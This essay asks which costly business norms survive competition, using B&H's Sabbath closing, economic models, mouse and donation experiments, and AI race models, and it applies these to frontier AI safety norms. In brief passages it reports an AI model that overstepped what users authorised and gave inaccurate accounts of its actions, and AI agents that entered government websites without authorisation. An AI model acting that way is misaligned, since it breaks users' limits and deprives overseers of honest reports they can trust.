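# Which costly norms have survived market competition, and whether the same mechanisms could protect AI safety norms

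## What a costly norm is, and how to tell whether one has survived

A costly norm is a shared rule of conduct that lowers a firm's profit when the firm follows it and its rivals don't. For example, some merchants closed on holy days while nearby competitors stayed open, and some craftsmen refused cheap materials that their competitors used. Some of these norms lasted for generations, while others collapsed once a rival could profit from breaking them. Why some last now matters for artificial intelligence too, because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have adopted their own safety rules while competing hard for customers.

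B&H is a camera and electronics retailer in Manhattan with Hasidic Jewish owners. Its *Hours and Operation* page lists the store as closed on Saturday and the online checkout as "Open 24/6". During the Sabbath, visitors to the website can fill a cart but cannot pay. According to a column carried by VINnews, a Jewish news site, the website reportedly brings in 70 percent of sales and closes for 25 hours a week, about 15 percent of the time. The columnist knew of no other major online retailer that did the same.

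On 28 September 2026, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the model fell short of the company's own safety standards because it went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. The same day, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic released a new model, which *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) advertised as at least 30 percent faster than its predecessor and up to 30 percent cheaper for most work.

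Both firms turned away business to keep a rule, even though a rival remained available to customers. B&H has been trading since 1973 and has not taken online orders on the Sabbath since at least 2010, while OpenAI made its decision about ten weeks ago.

### Norms, costs and competitive pressure

The judge Richard Posner and the economist Eric Rasmusen define a norm as "a social rule that does not depend on government" for its creation or enforcement. Their examples range from table manners to standard business practice. Norms and laws can overlap and reinforce each other, as they do for theft. Their paper *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions* (1999) lists six sanctions that uphold norms without police. Some breaches, like driving on the wrong side of the road, can harm the offender directly. Offenders may also feel guilt or shame without anyone else acting. A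 breach can also reveal something about the offender that makes others avoid dealing with them. Finally, one injured party may accept a loss to punish the offender, or a whole community may do so.

Punishing someone for breaking a norm is usually a burden that people take on voluntarily, so norms tend to be underenforced. The exception is a breach that reveals something useful about whoever committed it. A buyer who catches a supplier in a lie learns not to trust that supplier, so dropping the supplier punishes the lie and also leaves the buyer better off.

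A norm is costly if it would be expensive for a firm to keep when its competitors don't, before anything compensates the firm. Suppose every camera shop in a city closed on Saturday. Most customers would come on another day, so total sales would barely fall, and each shop would save a day's wages. Every owner might be better off, yet any shop that opened alone would get all the Saturday trade. The rule is still costly by this definition, because it would be expensive for a shop to close while the others opened. A shop whose customers reward it for closing is also keeping a costly norm, and the reward helps explain how the norm lasts.

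Competitive pressure is how much business a firm loses to rivals when its costs, or its time to market, exceed theirs. The textbook extreme is perfect competition, with many sellers, identical products, fully informed buyers and free entry. Price then falls to the cost of producing one more unit, which leaves a firm with nothing to spend on a rule its rivals ignore. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander drew a generally pessimistic conclusion from cases of this sort. In one, coffee growers adopt a new pesticide that raises yields but sickens customers, who do not know about it.

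The blogger thezvi, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, answers that most markets are nowhere near the extreme. Poisons do not keep turning up in coffee, and employers do not often pay the minimum wage. A few counterexamples like these are enough to refute the claim that competition always strips out every costly value, but they leave open which values last and why. Thezvi also says that the reassurance does not extend to an artificial general intelligence or any other very strong optimiser.

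### Selection and adaptation

Competition can remove a norm through selection, in which the firms that keep it shrink or fail, or through adaptation, in which firms abandon it to avoid shrinking or failing. Suppose all ten camera shops in a city close on Saturday, and twenty years later only two of ten do. Eight of the original shops may have failed and been replaced by shops that open on Saturday, or the same families may still own all ten and now open eight of them on Saturday. The number of shops that close on Saturday is the same in both cases, so a historian has to follow individual firms to tell which happened.

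Selection takes time and bankrupts firms. Adaptation can happen in an afternoon, before anyone has lost a sale, because managers only have to expect to lose. One common route to adaptation is the replacement argument: "if I refrain, someone else will do it anyway, so refraining achieves nothing." thezvi complains that people who reason this way treat every market as perfectly competitive and give up things they could have kept. If that is right, some norms collapsed under pressure that was mostly imagined. The two processes can also mix. For example, owners may fire a manager for keeping the norm and hire one who won't, which changes the firm's conduct even though nobody has been persuaded to drop the norm.

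In an industry with few firms, such as frontier AI, the more likely danger is adaptation, in which developers drop a safety rule without any of them going bankrupt.

Firms can also adapt toward a norm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had won them over. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's strategy, and in the same passage he grants that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

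### Three tests of survival

A norm has survived competition only if keeping it was costly, competitors were free to undercut those who kept it, and both the written rule and the conduct it requires lasted. Even the two opening examples do not easily meet all three conditions.

Cost is the easiest of the three to take for granted. B&H is shut for 15 percent of the week but may lose less than 15 percent of its sales, because a customer who wants a particular lens may wait until Saturday night. It loses the business of those who won't wait, and it has published no figure for that loss. OpenAI's cost is uncertain for a different reason. An assistant that oversteps its instructions and misreports its own work is a poor product as well as an unsafe one, so holding it back is also ordinary quality control. OpenAI might have lost some of the revenue it gave up in October anyway, through complaints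 and cancelled contracts.

A second delay shows that a decision can look more costly than it is. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next-generation model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, meaning how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values. He wrote that the company's approach had led it to accept "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). But Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

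The rise does not prove that the delay cost the company nothing. The stock had been trading for less than a month, and the announcement came with proposals for legislation and news that more than 100 further employees were moving to safety and security work. Investors may also have inferred that a model needing such precautions was very powerful. Still, anyone who assumes that caution must hurt a company would have expected the price to fall, and the person who used the word "costly" is the one whose reputation gains most if it is true. Lost contracts, or market share lost to a rival that did not wait, would be better evidence of a cost.

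The next thing to establish is whether competitors are free to undercut, meaning to break the norm so they can sell cheaper or move faster than those who keep it. If no one can, the norm's long life is weak evidence that it can survive competition, because norms can also persist through inertia. Posner and Rasmusen point out that norms are hard to get rid of once established, and give the spelling of "though" as an example of a poor convention that persists because it is difficult to change. B&H does well on this test because other electronics retailers can and do sell on Saturday.

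The AI case is weaker than it first looks. Anthropic's September model was a faster and cheaper complement to its larger one, and it launched with cybersecurity safeguards that no earlier model in its line had carried. A company that releases a model after it passes the company's own checks is competing, but it has not broken the norm that OpenAI kept. Fear of regulators could also have led OpenAI to delay its model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before the decision, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after it.

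The last test is whether the firm still acts on the norm. A written code can remain in place for years after everyone has stopped following it, so the best evidence comes from outsiders with no stake in the firm's reputation. One such outsider is Ohio State University, which buys from B&H and has no reason to exaggerate the retailer's religious observance. The university's *B&H Photo April 2025 Holiday Schedule* (2025) warned its buyers that B&H would close for Passover from 11 to 20 April and ship nothing until the 21st. According to the notice, buyers could still order online on several of those days but not on others.

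Reports of the AI delays conflict, so it is hard to establish even what the companies did. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, while Beaumont reports that it delayed the release. Nolan writes that Anthropic pushed back the training of its next model, while Johnson writes that it pushed back the public release and limited employees' use. These are different sacrifices, because a company that postpones a release can keep improving the model in private, whereas one that postpones training loses time it cannot easily recover. Whichever reports are right, a single decision does not yet show that a norm has persisted.

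### Survivorship bias

Studying costly norms only through the firms that still keep them is misleading. B&H is easy to find because it survived. 47th Street Photo, which helped pioneer discount electronics in New York, opened in 1967, filed for bankruptcy in 1992 and closed for good in 1997. Circuit City, a much larger competitor, also went bankrupt. To tell whether closing on Saturdays hurts a shop, we would need to know the hours of the shops that failed and how many Sabbath-keeping shops there were at the start. If a hundred opened and one remains, any of its traits, such as good prices, knowledgeable staff or an overhead conveyor belt, will look like the reason it survived.

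This is survivorship bias, and the way to correct for it is to study collapsed norms alongside surviving ones, preferably in the same trade and period. If shops that failed had the same loyal customers and devout owners as a shop that lasted, those features alone cannot explain the difference. Records can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making collapse look more common than it was. Many norms were never written down, and a rule is more likely to leave a paper trail when breaking it leads to a lawsuit or a strike than when everyone keeps it.

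### Six candidate mechanisms, and a rival explanation

A paid-for norm lasts because customers can recognise compliance and pay extra for it. The Jewish Press (2018) printed a letter to B&H from a non-Jewish customer whose order would not go through on a Friday night a week before Christmas. The writer looked up what Shabbat was and promised to be a customer for life. The writer also acknowledged that impatient shoppers may have gone elsewhere, but did not indicate how many.

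Posner and Rasmusen use a small model to show how a constraint can benefit the person it binds. An employer would pay a young woman 40 for work worth 50 to him. Once hired, she could steal 30 without detection, which would leave her with 70 and him with a loss of 20. An employer who foresees the theft does not hire her, and both get nothing. If her parents have raised her to feel guilt that would outweigh the 30, she would not steal, so the employer hires her and they end with 40 and 10. This works only because the employer can see that she has a conscience.

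A common rule is a law that binds all competitors, so compliance puts none of them at a disadvantage. Entry control keeps would-be violators out of the market through a licence, membership or other barrier. Shared exposure means that one firm's failure harms all its rivals, which gives them a reason to police each other.

Selective membership uses demanding requirements to screen out the uncommitted, so that those who remain can trust and help one another. Many of B&H's employees belong to the same Hasidic community as its owner, so keeping the Sabbath may partly serve this purpose there. Slack is profit above the competitive level, or owners' willingness to accept less profit, either of which lets a firm pay for a norm. B&H is privately held and has no outside shareholders who could object to its closing on Saturdays. At least three mechanisms could therefore explain how the norm has survived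 at B&H, and evidence from B&H alone can't distinguish between them.

The rival explanation is that the norm lasted because it stopped being costly. Changes in technology or demand can shrink the sacrifice until nobody has much reason to break the norm. B&H's website, for example, lets shoppers fill a cart during the Sabbath and check out afterwards, which presumably saves some sales that B&H would have lost with only a physical store. A costly norm has therefore survived only if it is still costly at the end of the period being examined, as well as at the beginning.

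thezvi summarises four escapes from ruinous competition in Alexander's essay: spare resources, cases where the harmful practice is not efficient, competition over things people value anyway, and coordination. In that order, they correspond roughly to slack, the cheap norm, the paid-for norm and the common rule. Alexander expected only coordination to hold in the long run. thezvi thought the list was incomplete, and it has no obvious place for shared exposure or selective membership.

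### Survival is no proof of merit

A norm can pass all three tests and still be a bad one. White shopkeepers who turned away Black customers under segregation gave up sales to keep a norm. Posner and Rasmusen observe that because norms can be harmful, the obstacles to creating them sometimes benefit society. Entry control is especially difficult to judge because a barrier that shuts out careless newcomers also shuts out careful ones with lower prices, and established firms profit in both cases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that AI companies coordinate on common safety standards, and acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which public rules are bent to suit the firms they are meant to restrain. Such standards could both make AI safer and protect incumbents, and their survival would not show which effect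 was larger.

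## Economic models of norms under competition

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, argued that perfect competition destroys every value except the one people compete on. One competitor gets ahead by giving up something everyone values, such as a day of rest. The others give it up too, or lose their place to someone less scrupulous. Once all of them have given it up, nobody is ahead any more and the day of rest is gone. Alexander called this a multipolar trap, because everyone in it would prefer the old arrangement but no one can restore it alone.

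Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the argument is mathematically sound but thinks few real markets are that competitive. His *Perfect Competition* adds that expecting perfect competition helps to produce it. Two players who know that a prisoner's dilemma will last exactly ten rounds can reason backwards from the tenth and betray each other in the first. Similarly, firms that expect rivals to force them to abandon a value may abandon it before they have to.

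He does allow for something worse, which he calls super-perfect competition. Ride-hailing companies, for example, paid heavily to enter a market that each hoped to dominate later. Too many entered, so they sold below cost and could not easily leave.

### A norm that adds 5 to a cost of 100

A high profit margin lets a firm afford a norm but gives it no reason to keep it. Suppose a product costs 100 to make and following the norm adds 5. If rivals who ignore the norm sell at 103, a firm that follows it loses 2 on every unit at that price, and it lasts only as long as its savings, however sincere the owner is. If the rivals sell at 120 instead, the firm still earns 15 per unit and can carry on indefinitely. But it gives up a quarter of its profit, which the owner could regain at any time by dropping the norm.

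Customers can give a firm a reason to comply. If they recognise compliance and pay 2 extra, the firm facing a price of 103 breaks even. If they pay 5 extra, the premium covers the full cost of the norm, and above that even an owner with no scruples will adopt it. Usually only some customers will pay extra. Suppose a fifth would pay 8 more. The first firm to serve them earns 6 a unit, twice what its rivals earn, until imitators push the premium down towards 5. The norm then survives in only about a fifth of the market.

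A fine, by contrast, deters a firm only if the expected penalty exceeds what the firm saves by breaking the norm. If a breach saves 5 per unit and brings a fine of F per unit with probability p, then pF must be greater than 5. If inspectors catch one breach in ten, F must exceed 50. A firm that sells 1,000 units would then owe 50,000 if caught. But if it has only 10,000 to lose before it goes bankrupt, its expected penalty is at most 1,000, while it saves 5,000 by breaking the norm. Raising the fine further would not deter this firm, so inspectors would have to catch more than half of all breaches.

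Where enforcement does work, the norm costs the firms little. Every firm now spends 105, the price rises from 103 towards 108, and each firm again earns 3 on each unit it sells. Customers pay for the norm, and the firms lose only the sales lost to the higher price. A common rule can therefore survive in a market where no single firm could afford to follow it alone.

### Poorer owners and richer societies

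The owner's scruples are fixed in this example. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, lets them depend on income. He assumes that owners value ethical conduct as a normal good, meaning they buy more of it as they get richer.

His leading case is child labour. One manufacturer hires children, who cost less than adults even after accounting for their lower output, and cuts prices. Competitors who disapprove have to match the lower price. Under the fiercest competition, they must hire children or close. Under milder competition, they stay open but earn less, and poorer owners spend less on acting on their principles. Families also compete for food or status, so a household that gains an advantage by sending its children to work pushes its neighbours to do the same. These pressures spread child labour through the whole trade without anybody becoming greedier.

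Under this mechanism, competition spreads misconduct only when the misconduct cuts costs. If an importer in a competitive market pays a bribe to avoid a tariff, its rivals have to match the saving, so the bribery spreads. But when an official demands a bribe for a permit the firm was already entitled to, the bribe raises the firm's costs, and the firm has good reason to complain.

Shleifer doubts that public opinion can save a norm soon enough, since most people want cheaper shoes now and do not ask who made them. Protest can move Nike because it earns extra profit from its name, but a subcontractor has no such profit to spend on better conduct. He also expects government regulation to fail where enforcement is weak. He is nonetheless hopeful about the long run, because competition drives innovation and growth, and richer societies spend more on ethical conduct, both through what they buy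 and through what they get their governments to enforce. He adds that their ideas of what is ethical also become less tribal.

He gives no model or estimate of how long this takes. Growth might bring a norm back decades after competition eliminated it, but that recovery would come too late to help the manufacturer who refused to hire children and went out of business, or to undo any permanent harm from breaking the norm.

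### When tougher competition makes no difference

*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) seems to contradict Shleifer's conclusion. It finds that more intense competition does not change ethical standards among firms that can cover their costs. In the model, several firms sell similar but not identical products, and each chooses a price and a moral standard. A higher standard may raise costs. It may also drive customers away, because some want the misconduct (such as a sick note for a healthy employee) and others cannot see the flaw that an honest seller would disclose.

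The result needs three assumptions. Owners care about consequences in proportion to quantity, so two tons of pollution trouble them twice as much as one. The cost of a higher standard is also proportional to output. And firms can change their prices freely.

Tougher competition then pulls in two directions. Customers switch more readily, so a firm can win more business by cutting its standards. But competition has also squeezed margins, so each customer won that way is worth less. Under the three assumptions the two effects cancel exactly. A firm raises its standard, a, up to the point where

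αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a).

Here α is the weight the owner puts on doing good, W′ is the good that a slightly higher standard does per unit sold, c′ is what it adds to the cost of a unit, and φ′ is the discount customers need to accept it. The formula does not include the number of rivals or how readily customers switch, because a firm can raise its standard and lower its price just enough to keep the same customers. The firm therefore only has to decide whether the higher standard is worth its cost on a single unit.

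The earlier example also shows that the margin does not affect whether an owner prefers to comply. Suppose an owner values compliance at 6 per unit. At a price of 120, complying brings 15 in money and 6 in satisfaction, and the total of 21 beats the 20 from breaking the norm. At 103, complying loses 2 in money but still brings 6 in satisfaction, and the total of 4 beats the 3 from breaking the norm. An owner who values compliance at 4 breaks the norm at both prices.

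Competition does affect what they can afford. At a price of 103, the scrupulous owner loses money on every sale, however much they value compliance. Dewatripont and Tirole treat this case as an exception to their result. Non-profits and highly ethical firms may lose money at the standard they want. If customers favour the lower standard or are fooled by it, intense competition forces such firms down to the standard of their least ethical rival. In a market of non-profits, one profit-seeking entrant can be enough to bring down every firm's standard. If all the owners had valued compliance at 6, the price would have settled near 108 and no firm would have lost money. The scrupulous firm loses money because it has a less scrupulous competitor, so entry control could matter more to a norm's survival than the number of firms.

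Fixed prices are another exception. Doctors or notaries can't compete on price when a regulator sets their fees, so they compete on how lax or strict they are. Additional rivals then make standards worse if clients want lax service and better if clients want high standards.

Dewatripont and Tirole also differ from Shleifer by treating an owner's utility as the sum of profit and moral satisfaction, so losing 1,000 in profit matters no more to a struggling owner than to a rich one. Shleifer assumes that owners care less about ethics as they get poorer, which looks right for a family workshop that lives on its takings. Dewatripont and Tirole's assumption fits a company whose shareholders each hold a small part of their wealth in it.

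The result also doesn't cover someone who follows a rule for its own sake. If an owner gets the same satisfaction from a clean record however much the firm sells, keeping that record costs more as sales grow but is no more satisfying, so competition that makes each firm bigger weakens the rule. B&H's Sabbath closing looks like a rule of this kind, because the religious duty stays the same while the lost sales grow with the business.

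### The replacement argument

Dewatripont and Tirole wrote partly in answer to the claim that if a firm refuses to do something, "someone else will." That argument appeals only to people who care about the total harm in the world, not to those who care only about whether they take part in it.

Even for people who care about total harm, the argument that someone else will do it anyway depends on how many customers switch to a competitor. Suppose a doctor refuses to overprescribe opioids and loses 100 patients. If all 100 find a laxer doctor, the refusal has prevented nothing. If 90 do and the other 10 go without, it has prevented ten harmful prescriptions. Competitors may also replace none of the lost output. When firms commit to quantities before they learn the price, as in Cournot competition, a firm that raises its standard does not cause its rivals to produce more.

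The argument is also weaker when a firm keeps a standard than when it refuses to trade, because replacement matters only for the business the firm loses. A factory that fits a filter and keeps its customers by charging slightly less has not been replaced, and its products now do less harm.

### Entry by many small firms

The number of firms in a market does not predict misconduct very well. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) compares two British scandals. In one, firms missold payment protection insurance in a market with 6,619 active sellers. The other involved LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark set by between 7 and 18 banks.

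His model starts with misconduct that a manager considers calmly, weighing the extra profit against guilt and the expected penalty. New firms affect this decision by changing prices. They also leave each existing firm with fewer clients, but that shrinks all three factors by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the decision. In a mass market, where buyers see little difference between sellers, firms cut prices to win customers back. Their margins fall, and since the penalty takes away profits, they have less to lose by getting caught, so misconduct increases. In a niche market, the customers who stay are the loyal ones, so firms raise prices and earn more on each client. Misconduct then falls because firms have more to lose. He gives credit cards as one example of a niche market, since hundreds of American banks issued them and interest rates stayed far above the cost of funds.

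People react to some misconduct with immediate revulsion rather than calculation. Thanassoulis treats this revulsion as a fixed cost, the same for one client as for a thousand. A small firm in a crowded market can't earn enough from the misconduct to outweigh that cost, so such markets stay clean. With a few larger firms, the same market can settle into either clean conduct or widespread misconduct.

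The model's weak point is the difficulty of classifying dilemmas. Thanassoulis conjectures that money laundering provokes revulsion and misselling does not, but he calls the question open. If he is right, professional training that turns ethical choices into reflexes should help most where many small firms compete on price, as independent financial advisers do. In a market with a few large firms, such training could backfire by making possible an outcome in which everyone misbehaves.

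### Agreements among rivals

Rivals who compete repeatedly can sustain an agreement by threatening to punish anyone who breaks it. Dewatripont and Tirole apply the standard test to firms that collude on price. Suppose n firms with equal costs sell identical products and together earn a profit of 1 each period, so that each gets 1/n. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns almost 1 before they notice. The others then cut their prices to cost forever, and no firm makes a profit again.

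The discount factor δ is the value today of 1 received next period. Keeping the agreement is worth 1/n divided by (1 − δ), and breaking it is worth 1. No firm gains by breaking it as long as δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three firms and 0.95 for twenty. Three firms can therefore keep the agreement at interest rates up to 50 percent per period, but twenty can keep it only at rates up to about 5 percent.

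These figures assume that firms detect cheating after one period, that they carry out the threat, that no outsider enters and that nobody knows when the game will end. Slower detection makes cooperation harder to sustain. If cheating stays hidden for four periods, three firms need a discount factor of 0.90.

Agreeing on a norm is harder still. If firms hold the price at 125 for the earlier product, which costs 105 with the norm and 100 without it, a loyal firm earns 20 a unit on its share of sales. A firm that drops the norm and slightly undercuts the price earns nearly 25 a unit on all sales. For the agreement to hold, the discount factor must now be at least 0.73 with three firms and 0.96 with twenty.

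If the firms agree on the norm but compete freely on price, the price drops to 105 and no firm earns a profit. A firm that cheats makes almost 5 a unit for one period and has no future profits to lose, so the agreement fails however patient the firms are. Rivals can police a norm in this way only if they have profits to lose. Those profits could come from fixing prices, which competition law generally forbids, or from selling products different enough that each firm can charge more than its costs.

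### Races where the prize is being first

A technology race may have no later period in which to punish a team for breaking a norm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

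A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters in the race, and when it is high, a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Take teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Against that, it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The two balance when s = μ/(en), and if that comes to more than 1 every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and his co-authors derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's.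 With μ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them usually makes the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does giving teams more information about capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. However, adding teams makes the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks.

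Enmity matters so much because it measures how much a team loses when another team wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model by adding a promise from the winner to share its profits. Sharing should have much the same effect as lower enmity, since a team loses less when the winner shares.

In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and cannot react to one another, only the winner's precautions matter, and a disaster is equally bad for every team. Later models change these assumptions and produce different results.

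*To regulate or not* (Han and co-authors, 2019) models a race in which only the careless team bears the risk of an accident. Teams race over many rounds. Safe teams pay a cost in each round and move at speed 1, while unsafe teams pay nothing and move faster. In a follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams split each round's income in proportion to their speed. If the income is 4, safety costs 1 and an unsafe team moves three times as fast, then an unsafe team facing a safe one earns 3, and the safe team earns nothing after costs. Two safe teams earn 1 each, and two unsafe teams earn 2 each. An unsafe team therefore earns more whatever the other team does, until it has an accident. Because the accident harms only the careless team, a high enough risk makes caution the selfish choice even without a rule. The model fits a product failure that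 ruins one company's reputation, but not a catastrophe that also harms careful teams.

Timing can also give competitors a reason not to race. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled a race to deploy a risky technology in which teams can learn more by waiting. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage leads firms to deploy too early, especially when their systems share the same technology. They also find the opposite failure, in which firms delay so that a rival discovers the dangers at its own expense.

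*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry that divides a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts it towards speed and raises the risk. The model also formalizes Alexander's trap, since past a critical market size, firms race towards artificial general intelligence even though each expects to be worse off for reaching it.

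### Races in which rivals can respond

Firms that can observe and respond to each other may restrain themselves without a law. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, g, which is slower than full speed. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms are exposed to the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

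The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. When it is high, racing at full speed is not stable, but a pattern in which the leader slows down to match safety is. In between, both are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. The boundaries between these cases are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers it.

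In one of their worked cases, the danger is 0.9, between the boundaries of 0.5 and 1. Both firms would be better off if both paced themselves. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 from racing at once. That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to rule out slowing down first. Mowshowitz's point about expectations holds exactly in this middle range, where a race can happen just because both sides expect one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a related argument that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium, depending on the size of the leader's advantage and how much the winner gains.

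Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion from Armstrong about information. When firms can hide their internal models for a while before deploying them, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival finds out. In the middle range, restraint then survives only if the delay is short enough. The two results are compatible because Armstrong's teams can use what they know about a rival only to decide how much risk to take, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to respond to a broken promise.

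Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster competing developers go than they would under a common rule. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower lowers the total danger because it leaves more time for safety research. Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must lower that danger before a developer will accept the delay. Under a common rule that maximises the developers' joint payoff, the threshold is 0.25 percent. For one of three developers deciding alone, it is 0.75 percent, because each counts only a third of the danger it creates. Competition for the prize raises the threshold by another 7.5 percentage points.

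| Gan's scenario | Months from automated coding to AI that surpasses top human experts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 18 | 75% |
| Three developers, prize unaffected by speed | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule on speed | 69 | 6% |
| Two developers racing | 28 | 53% |
| Four developers racing | 15 | 81% |

These numbers are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that three developers would race at the assumed speed, so the model can't prove that the prize causes the race. The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule also depends on the order of the calculation. It is 91 percent if Gan removes the contest first and 39 percent if Gan removes it second.

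In one of Gan's experiments, every developer must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, but can still choose its speed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. It would have fallen further, but the developers respond by racing harder and putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. A norm that requires one kind of precaution can therefore increase competition in areas the norm doesn't cover.

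The models also differ on whether one developer's restraint reduces the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes only from the most advanced system. If two firms are level and one pauses while the other keeps racing, the danger is unchanged, so the replacement argument holds. In Gan's model, every developer's work adds to the danger, so a developer that slows down reduces it even if its rivals don't, though by far less than a common rule would. The replacement argument is therefore stronger for risks that only the leading model poses than for accidents that could happen at any company.

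## Laboratory experiments on markets and morals

Economists have to assume in their models how much people care about doing right, but experimenters can measure it by offering people real money for a harmful choice and varying the setting at random. If people accept less money for the same harm when they trade than when they decide alone, trading has probably weakened their scruples.

### Ten euros or a mouse's life

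*Morals and Markets* (2013) reports an experiment that Armin Falk and Nora Szech ran with 787 people in Bonn in 2012. Participants could accept money in exchange for the death of a laboratory mouse. The mice were healthy but surplus to research, so laboratories would normally have killed them. Participants watched a video of a mouse being killed with gas. If someone refused the money, the researchers bought a mouse and looked after it.

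In an experiment described in Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46 percent of the 124 people who decided alone took 10 euros and let a mouse die. Other participants traded in pairs, with a seller who held a mouse bargaining with a buyer over how to split 20 euros. If they agreed, the mouse died. In these pairs, 72 percent of sellers were willing to accept 10 euros or less. In a third group, which traded in a larger market, the share was 76 percent. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) describes this market as having seven buyers and nine sellers. When people traded goods with no moral stake, the setting made little difference.

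In *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a University of Bonn press release, Falk and Szech suggest that traders share the guilt and can tell themselves, "If I don't buy or sell, someone else will." That excuse is the replacement argument, but it can't explain most of their result. A seller paired with a single buyer saves the mouse for certain by refusing to trade, and moving from pairs to a larger market raised the share of sellers willing to let a mouse die by only four percentage points.

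Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, objected that Falk and Szech had mislabelled their conditions, because shoppers usually take or leave a fixed price, as the people deciding alone did, and seldom haggle. They also pointed out that the share of mice killed was only slightly higher in pairs (47.7 percent) than when people decided alone (45.9 percent), because many willing sellers never reached a deal. Falk and Szech replied that if trading had not changed anyone's scruples, both members of a pair would have been willing only 21 percent of the time (0.459 × 0.459). Breyer and Weimann answered that a deal doesn't need two such people, since someone who wants 8 euros can trade with someone who wants 12.

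### Ten chances to give in

The people who decided alone chose once, while the traders played ten rounds, one of which counted for payment. Falk and Szech classified each trader by the lowest price they would accept in any round, so a trader had ten chances to count as willing to kill.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the two differences. They replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for surgery for a leprosy patient in India. Participants could have up to 20 francs instead. In a separate test, 61 of 62 people expected others to call taking the money socially inappropriate. These are the shares willing to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less:

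| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41% | 69% |
| Two people bargain | 42% | 75% |

Repetition had a large effect, while bargaining had almost none. But each condition had only about a hundred people, so the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point difference.

People did not become steadily more willing to cancel the donation over the ten rounds. About 40 percent of those who decided without bargaining named the same price every time, and they were no more willing to cancel than people who chose once. Among the others, whose prices varied, 89 percent counted as willing by their lowest price but only 42 percent by their highest. Much of the effect therefore comes from judging people by their worst round. This is a fair way to judge norms that a single lapse breaks, such as a shop's rule of closing every Saturday, which it must keep about 2,600 times in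 fifty years.

### Markets where anyone can be replaced

In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) had five buyers and five sellers trade for small profits. Each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one version, each person could trade only once, so refusing could reduce the number of trades. In another, any trader could serve the whole market, so as long as others were willing to trade, "someone else will do it anyway" was true and refusing changed nothing.

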